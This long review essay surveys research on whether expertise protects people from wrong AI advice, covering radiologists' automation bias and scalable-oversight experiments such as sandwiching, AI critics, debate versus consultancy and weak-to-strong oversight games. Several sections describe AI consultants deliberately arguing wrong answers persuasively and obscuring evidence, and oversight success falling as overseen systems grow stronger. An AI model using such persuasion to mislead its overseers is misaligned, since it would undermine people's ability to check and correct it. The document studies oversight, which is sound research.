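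As models improve, an expert who disagrees with a model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an expert gets 95% of problems right, a model gets 98% right, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 problems, only the expert would be wrong on 49 and only the model would be wrong on 19, so the expert would be wrong in 72% of those 68 cases.

An expert still has to work out who is right. The model's answer helps by showing where to look. But researchers usually look again only when the two answers differ, so they can miss a mistake that appears in both.

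Research also involves more than calculations with definite answers. Chandra and colleagues say that experts still have to choose which questions are worth asking, and that agents tend to propose problems with too much uninteresting detail. They also find agents poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and did not measure either weakness.

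### More ideas than scientists can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their results suggest that as AI makes some parts of research faster, the bottleneck is moving to experiments and checking. Scientists who reported saving time with AI saved an average of just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

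Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking what it produced. About 44% of all the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI.

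Testing can be slow even when there is enough expertise. If an AI predicts what a protein does, a biologist may know exactly how to test the prediction but have to wait for equipment, materials or living cells. More reviewers wouldn't shorten that wait. But when there are more hypotheses, scientists have to make more decisions about which ones to test, and those decisions take domain knowledge.

Records of scientists' AI use also suggest that they give harder work more attention. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. Some of these follow-ups were probably ordinary editing, and the messages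 don't show what the scientists checked elsewhere. Still, if agents take on more specialised research, the scientists who understand it may have to spend more of their time on follow-up.

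## Does expertise protect radiologists from wrong AI advice?

Studies of radiologists compare experts with novices, which the studies of agents' logs didn't do. Radiologists train for years to read X-rays and other scans, and some hospitals have used AI alongside them since 2019 or earlier. Researchers can compare a radiologist's reading with a reference diagnosis, so they can measure the effect of wrong AI advice on accuracy and check whether experienced radiologists are misled less often.

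Radiologists can check AI advice more easily than most people who oversee agents can check an agent's work. Their AI usually gives a label, a probability or a mark on the image, rather than thousands of lines of code. They can check it by redoing the task, because reading the same image and forming their own opinion takes only minutes. Someone reviewing an agent's payment code can't write their own version first. The protection that expertise gives radiologists may therefore not extend to reviewers who can't redo the work.

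### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues divided 27 radiologists into three groups by experience. The radiologists had to assign each mammogram the right category in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast scans. The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

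| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were much more accurate than the others when the AI's advice was wrong, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. When the advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. If the AI were wrong in only one case in 100, the very experienced group's overall accuracy would be less than three percentage points above the inexperienced group's. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that experience hardly mattered.

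The 45.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five very experienced radiologists. Nobody read these mammograms without advice, so the ones shown with wrong advice may have been harder to read. The very experienced group may have done better because they were better at reading difficult mammograms rather than at resisting advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

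The three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at those spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced group, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the most experienced group.

The least experienced radiologists also gained the most from the AI. They caught all the real aneurysms with it and 69% without it, while the other two groups caught nearly all of them either way. They were right to pay attention to the AI, but they had trouble telling which of its marks to ignore. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings, up from nine without AI.

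Legal pressure, as well as knowledge, influenced these decisions, and more training wouldn't remove that pressure. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that possible legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar pattern in a study led by Filippo Pesapane. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used them. When they saw the AI's rating first, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered ratings 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Each group had only two people, so this difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other two experiments, in which experience also reduced the effect of wrong advice without always removing it.

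### When experts reject good advice

Experts who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear examinations, provides an example from outside radiology. Professors accepted the AI's recommendation 66% of the time when it disagreed with their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. When the professors rejected the recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

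*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists also relied too little on AI. Eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans, and the study checked their diagnoses against biopsy results. The radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, largely because they overruled it too often.

The researchers then showed each radiologist their own score and the AI's, and asked them to read another set of scans with the AI's prediction visible from the start. The radiologists followed the AI more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A radiologist can't tell whether an AI is right about a particular patient just from knowing that it is more accurate on average.

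### Explanations that persuade

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from language models that gave reasons for their suggestions. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but better-written reasons made readers more likely to accept them.

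The study reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90% chance means odds of 9. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something changes. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 0.54 for higher expertise and 1.71 for better reasons.

If a reader had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, higher expertise would reduce that chance to 35% (an odds ratio of 0.54), and better reasons would raise it to 63% (an odds ratio of 1.71). If the suggestion were so plausible that the reader had a 90% chance of accepting it, higher expertise would reduce that only to 83%. Song and colleagues measured expertise and the quality of reasons on different scales, so the two ratios don't show which matters more.

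In one case, a woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, but the lump was a different kind of tumour. Four of five readers accepted the model's suggestion, which came with a detailed description of the lump's position and appearance. To reject a suggestion like this, a reader needs to know what else could look the same, and that information may not be in the model's explanation.

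Ignoring well-written explanations wouldn't be a good solution, because the explanations also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions. The format of an explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each and varied the format of the AI's explanations. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. Lists of possible diagnoses, which doctors routinely use, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists more to check.

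In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But the session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings. If the heatmaps still reflected the original ratings, radiologists could have noticed that the two didn't match, a clue they wouldn't have when the AI makes its own mistakes.

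Some of these systems also rely on the reader's expertise for their input. AuntMinnie describes another study in which 12 readers wrote descriptions of 40 brain scans, and language models suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The models' accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. A less experienced reader who describes a scan badly may therefore get worse advice, and is probably also less able to recognise that it is wrong.

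### Why experience may not predict who benefits

Experience seems to offer radiologists some protection against wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably predict which of them benefit from AI overall. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Yu and colleagues analysed data from 140 of them in 2024 and, according to the paper, found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist improved.

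Yu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the other studies, because they measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. The invented example below, in which the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, shows how two radiologists could gain equally from AI but handle its mistakes very differently.

| Cases diagnosed correctly | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): without AI → with AI | 56 → 66 | 70 → 75 |
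| AI wrong (20 cases): without AI → with AI | 12 → 6 | 16 → 15 |
| All 100 cases: without AI → with AI | 68 → 72 | 86 → 90 |

Both radiologists make a net gain of four correct diagnoses. The novice gains ten from good advice and loses six to bad advice, while the expert gains five and loses one. The equal net gain is useful to a hospital deciding whom to give an AI tool, but a hospital that wants someone to catch the tool's mistakes needs the results from the 20 cases where the AI is wrong.

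Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and also considered their calibration, meaning how well they judged their own accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if they are 90% sure on average, and overconfident if they are 98% sure. Better calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration.

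These differences were small. Average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point with AI, and a typical difference in calibration was associated with a change of about the same size. In several of Martin's alternative analyses, the link with calibration was no longer statistically significant. Still, it is plausible that people use advice better when they know how often they are wrong, and that someone can read scans well without knowing this.

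### Counting the same clue twice

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to explain why the AI helped so little. Their radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

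Radiologists could interpret X-rays using the patient's history, which the AI didn't have. For example, a cloudy patch might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues think one reason is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen, even though both come from the same X-ray.

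Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, which means odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a shadow that is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds become 6 to 9, so the chance of disease is 40%. The AI then flags the disease because of the same shadow. Its flag adds no information, so the chance should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the flag as a separate clue of the same strength will multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, and put the chance at 80%.

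Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the statistical model that best fits their data, radiologists give their own reading almost full weight, but give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent of that reading. The table applies these estimates to the example.

| What the AI noticed | Correct chance of disease | Chance a typical radiologist would give |
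|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 40% | 53% |
| A separate clue of the same strength | 80% | 53% |

The radiologist gives the same estimate whether the AI's advice reflects a clue they have already noticed or a new one, so the estimate is too high in the first case and too low in the second. Knowing more about lungs might not help. The radiologist needs to know what the AI responds to and how much that overlaps with what they have already noticed.

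People who review AI agents' work could make the same mistake. When an agent builds a refund feature, its code, tests and summary may all rest on one wrong assumption, but a reviewer could count them as three separate signs that the feature works.

### Assistance or delegation

If radiologists are this bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's, a hospital might do better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues used the experiment's results to calculate which of three options was best for each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They counted both the harm from mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time, which they put at $10 a case.

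When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction, but the AI alone did better still. Involving a radiologist in such a case would cost money and make the result worse. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. Under the calculation, most cases therefore go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

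The split of cases between radiologists and AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For airspace opacity, the cloudy patch described above, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. At a high enough cost, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly working without AI. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own, far more cases would go to a radiologist using AI.

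This kind of delegation reduces the hours radiologists spend reading scans, but not necessarily the skill they need, because the scans they still read would be ones the AI was unsure about. A hospital that hired less skilled readers because it needed only half as many readings could lose much of the benefit.

Nobody has tested this policy on new patients. Radiologists who knew they were seeing only the uncertain cases might read them differently. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. A radiologist can read an X-ray without seeing the AI's prediction, but a reviewer can't check an agent's code without seeing it.

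A hospital could instead have radiologists make their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. Pesapane's results suggest that this offers little protection. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases when they saw it after making their own. An initial diagnosis at least records what the radiologist thought, so the hospital can see which way the AI changed their mind.

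### AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence that radiologists can work well with AI comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women. The trial compared AI-supported reading with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Its final results were published in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the main figures.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
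|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in cancers found between screening rounds could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that AI-supported reading missed more cancers. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

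AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, screening 100 women would take about 112 readings instead of 200. That is more than one reading per woman, so the AI appears to have mainly replaced second readings. Radiologists spent less time on screening, but the trial doesn't show that less skilled radiologists could have done the work.

The trial also does not contradict Dratsch and colleagues, who made 30% of the advice in their main set wrong to study the effects of wrong advice. An AI system can mislead radiologists when it is wrong and still improve screening overall if it is right often enough.

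### Learning or complacency?

Radiologists may check AI less carefully as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines more than 117,000 scans read by 389 radiologists at a large US hospital system, before and after it introduced AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists disagreed with it 30% of the time in the first year and 12% by the second.

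Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. If 88 of every 100 flags were correct, radiologists who rejected 30 must have dismissed at least 18 real clots, so rejecting only 12 could be a big improvement. If only 70 were correct, rejecting 30 could have been exactly right, and radiologists who rejected 12 must have accepted at least 18 false alarms.

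Some patients had another scan within 30 days, which gives limited evidence about who had been right. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the later scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. The reported percentages imply that this group had only 26 patients. A clot could also have formed or dissolved between scans, and patients who needed a second scan probably weren't typical.

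Death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, which is mildly reassuring. But radiologists rejected an AI flag in only 1.7% of all scans, so even a serious change in how well they handled flags might barely affect the overall death rate.

Experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the AI. The most experienced quarter accepted 81% of its flags and those with six to ten years' experience accepted 87%, but this difference could be due to chance. Agreement rates also don't measure who was right, so more experienced radiologists could still have been better at choosing which flags to reject.

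Records of how radiologists used the software don't settle the question either. Radiologists who pointed at the AI's highlighted image most often, which suggests they were looking at its evidence, rejected about 19% of its flags, as did those who pointed at it least often. Those in between rejected as few as 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists rejected flags after examining them closely, while others mostly ignored the AI.

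Not all radiologists grew steadily more trusting of the AI. Among those who disagreed with it most often, the share of its flags they rejected fell from about 65% at first to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. These may not have been the same people each year, and the system's interface changed during the study.

The hospital could distinguish learning from complacency by asking specialists to diagnose a random sample of each year's flagged scans without seeing the AI's answer or the original radiologist's. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the correct flags while still rejecting the false ones. If they had become complacent or lost some of their skill, they would accept more of the false ones too.

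## Can AI help non-experts supervise stronger systems?

Unlike radiologists, many people who oversee agents can't check the work by redoing it, and fewer will be able to as agents improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. Most give the reviewer help from an AI, such as a list of possible faults or an argument against the answer under review. If the help were good enough, the online shop's payments manager could safely approve payment code that he can't read.

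To test such a method, researchers have to know the right decision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the AI to do the task as well as they can without help from the experts, who supply the reference answers at the end. At the shop, the payments manager would question an AI about the code and decide, and an engineer would then tell him whether the code was faulty. If non-experts regularly reached the experts' answers, that would be some reason to trust the method on tasks that no expert can judge.

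### Early tests with exam questions

Sandwiching needs questions that experts answer much better than non-experts, even when the non-experts can search the web. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of such multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would get 25%.

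The leading AI models have since overtaken those experts on GPQA, so researchers can no longer use it for sandwiching, which requires experts who outperform the model. Researchers have to find harder tasks as AI improves, and on the hardest ones the experts' own answers may be wrong, as Chandra and colleagues found with physics calculations.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version of the test with a 2022 chatbot. Five people answered 100 exam questions with its help, many of them on specialised subjects, and then another 100 without it. Five others did the same with questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and had only five minutes per question. The researchers left out one person from each group who did better alone than the AI, because the test requires people who know less than the AI. No experts took part, so the table uses published estimates of expert performance.

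| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, participants using the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap between themselves and the experts. The other column has less to do with expertise, because its "experts" were people who had time to read the story, and the chatbot mainly saved participants reading time.

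Even the exam result may have little to do with skilful supervision. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. This could be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a strategy without any checking, in which people answer from memory when they can and copy the AI when they can't.

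Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they copied the AI instead of guessing, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score 76%, almost the same as they scored with its help. Their own knowledge could therefore account for the whole improvement. This doesn't prove that they used the strategy, and some described cleverer ones, such as asking about each option in a fresh conversation to expose contradictions. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score only about two percentage points higher than the AI alone.

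### Research can make people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban so that people would have little knowledge of their own to add. In their first experiment, people who questioned an AI were less accurate than the AI. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers did better than the other half on the questions the AI got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

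People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

Freelancers with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A separate group of ten people, who had the web but no AI help, also scored 73%.

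Online research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. An AI's wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may start to believe the conclusion.

Scores varied widely among the ten people without AI help. Two scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Some non-experts may be far better than others at researching an unfamiliar subject, but ten people are too few to establish this. Among the freelancers, experience in law, medicine or invented languages had no clear effect on the results. However, the study relied on the freelancers' own reports of their experience and didn't compare them with specialists.

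### AI critics

An AI can also help by pointing out specific faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code in studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024). Some of the criticisms described problems that did not exist.

With an AI critic, a reviewer can concentrate on confirming the faults it reports, but still can't rule out others. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Whether better AI helps reviewers therefore depends on whether critics improve faster than the work becomes harder to criticise.

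### One round of debate and one of consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. They normally have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

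Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give an example of a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The judge has to decide whether the United States banned these flights, constraining an existing market, or funded exploratory research and concluded that they weren't viable.

In the first round, Debater 1 points out that the United States banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 because of sonic booms, and that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. Debater 2 claims that the research showed commercial supersonic flight to be unworkable, so there was nothing to ban. The debaters can respond to each other in two more rounds.

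A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject Debater 2's story immediately, but one who hasn't must decide which debater is making things up, and the experiment didn't allow judges to look anything up. A careful judge might also question the answer counted as correct, because the ban came three years before Concorde carried paying passengers. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them, so this experiment lacks the expert reference answers that sandwiching requires.

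In a consultancy round, a consultant assigned to defend the false statement could describe the research programme in detail without mentioning Concorde. The judge could ask whether any supersonic airliner was flying at the time, but would have to think of the question and then decide whether the reply was true. In debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up Concorde without being asked.

Michael and colleagues saw this problem in their 2023 experiments with human consultants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

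### Evidence that the judge can't see

Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024. In both studies, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to agree with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit when people judged short debates about long texts.

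Debate may therefore have helped in the hidden-story experiments largely because the debaters quoted the passages that mattered. That would help a reviewer who doesn't have time to read a 7,000-word agent log. It would help less if the reviewer could see all the code but couldn't understand it, because debate would then have to make up for missing expertise rather than save reading time.

The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is in practice, because a consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than an AI that gives the answer it thinks is right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method helped human judges more than a modern AI model free to choose its own answer.

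### Human judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about topics such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The table shows the results for people who judged alone. The number of people is calculated from the published percentages.

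| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

Debate mostly changed people's minds in the right direction. Consultancy changed more minds, but about equally in both directions, and raised confidence more.

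The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its final score is still poor. If 92 people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower.

The low starting score is partly a result of the design. The researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a wrong belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so they randomly removed some responses when too many people held one view. Real reviewers might hold fewer misconceptions. In the debate group, scores rose from 62% to 70% among judges who began with the right general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the wrong one. If nine in ten judges had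 begun with the right belief, the same rates would have given a final score of about 68%.

Those figures also give a rough idea of how much debate can make up for missing knowledge. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 percentage points to 26, so people's prior beliefs still made a large difference. But a correct belief about whether supersonic aircraft exist is far less than expertise, and the experiment had no expert judges for comparison.

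The best result came from combining judges. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of those who were more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The gain is useful, but it takes three people's time and still leaves about one decision in three wrong. Discussing the question in a chat room made people more confident but not more accurate.

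A company could also keep only the confident judgements, but someone else would have to decide the rest. After a debate, judges were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgements, and 75% of those confident judgements were right.

Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker AI, did much better than these people without any debate, choosing the right statement about 85% of the time. A company that only wanted the right answer to questions like these would do better to ask that model. Human judges become important when nobody can assume that the AI is being honest, but the experiment shows how little a person without relevant knowledge may add.

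### When a judge already has a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) offers a somewhat stronger case for debate. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The AI systems could draw on reference sources, so part of the benefit may again have come from evidence the judges lacked.

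In 140 consultancy sessions, a judge who was initially right faced a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge was still right at the end of only 49% of these sessions. A single persuasive AI may therefore talk a reviewer out of a correct answer.

In these sessions, judges with mainstream views kept the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics. Someone may correctly believe that masks help prevent infection and still not know how a homemade mask compares with a surgical one. The sceptics may also have been less willing to accept what an AI told them, which would have helped here regardless of their medical knowledge.

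### What a judge needs in order to use a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. All their judges were AI models. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, and no model had to argue for an answer it assessed as wrong.

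The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem or just summarised what the other models said. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

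| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No significant change | 82% → 31% |
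| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | No significant change | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic's opinion. Because the stronger critics were always paired with judges that tested their claims, the experiment can't show which factor matters more. Five pairs are also too few for a general rule.

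Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairs that didn't improve, so this generation-verification gap wasn't enough to make the critic useful to the judge. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first response, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. A company could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

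These findings suggest that human judges will still need to be able to test a claim that a fault exists, though they may not need to be able to find the fault themselves. This is an inference, since no people took part. Suppose a critic warns the shop that a dropped connection could charge a customer twice. An engineer can settle the matter quickly by looking for the identifier that prevents this. The payments manager understands why a double charge would be serious but doesn't know how to check for the identifier. Unless somebody tests a purchase with a dropped connection, he has to decide whether the critic or the agent sounds more convincing.

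The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers. A judge who can only test objections will miss any fault the critic misses. Catching those faults still requires someone who can search the code independently.

### Wider gaps in ability

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen AI gets stronger. They used four games in which a weaker AI tried to oversee a stronger one, including debate and a search for planted flaws in code. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

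According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in the debate game for a given difference in ratings, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. The study also considered chains of oversight, in which a weak system oversees a stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. A chain makes each gap smaller but gives oversight more chances to fail. For example, if each step worked 90% of the time, all five steps in a chain would work only 59% of the time.

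Recchia and colleagues report more encouraging results for debate, where more capable judges won more often and stronger debaters didn't make judges win less. But the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Either way, the result gives no reason to choose less knowledgeable judges. People also can't improve as quickly as AI models do, so a reviewer who can supervise today's more capable models may not be able to supervise next year's.

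### Splitting the work among specialists

Some tasks cover more fields than any one person knows. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists only to rule out answers in their own fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

Suppose an AI chooses among four possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialist. For each patient, the researchers pick one of the four at random and ask its specialist whether that is the right diagnosis. If the specialist says no, they record whether the AI had avoided the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. They can then estimate how often the AI is right:

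accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

Here *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 such cases. Those 70 answers all avoid the ruled-out option. In the other 30, the specialist rules out one of three wrong diagnoses at random, so the AI will have chosen that one about 10 times. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option about 90 times, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

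The researchers can learn this without anyone knowing the full diagnosis in those 100 cases, but they would need about 386 rulings of this kind from specialists to match the precision of 100 complete diagnoses. The number rises quickly with more options or a less accurate AI. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, as in one of Yin and colleagues' tests on financial reports, matching one complete answer would take 71 rulings.

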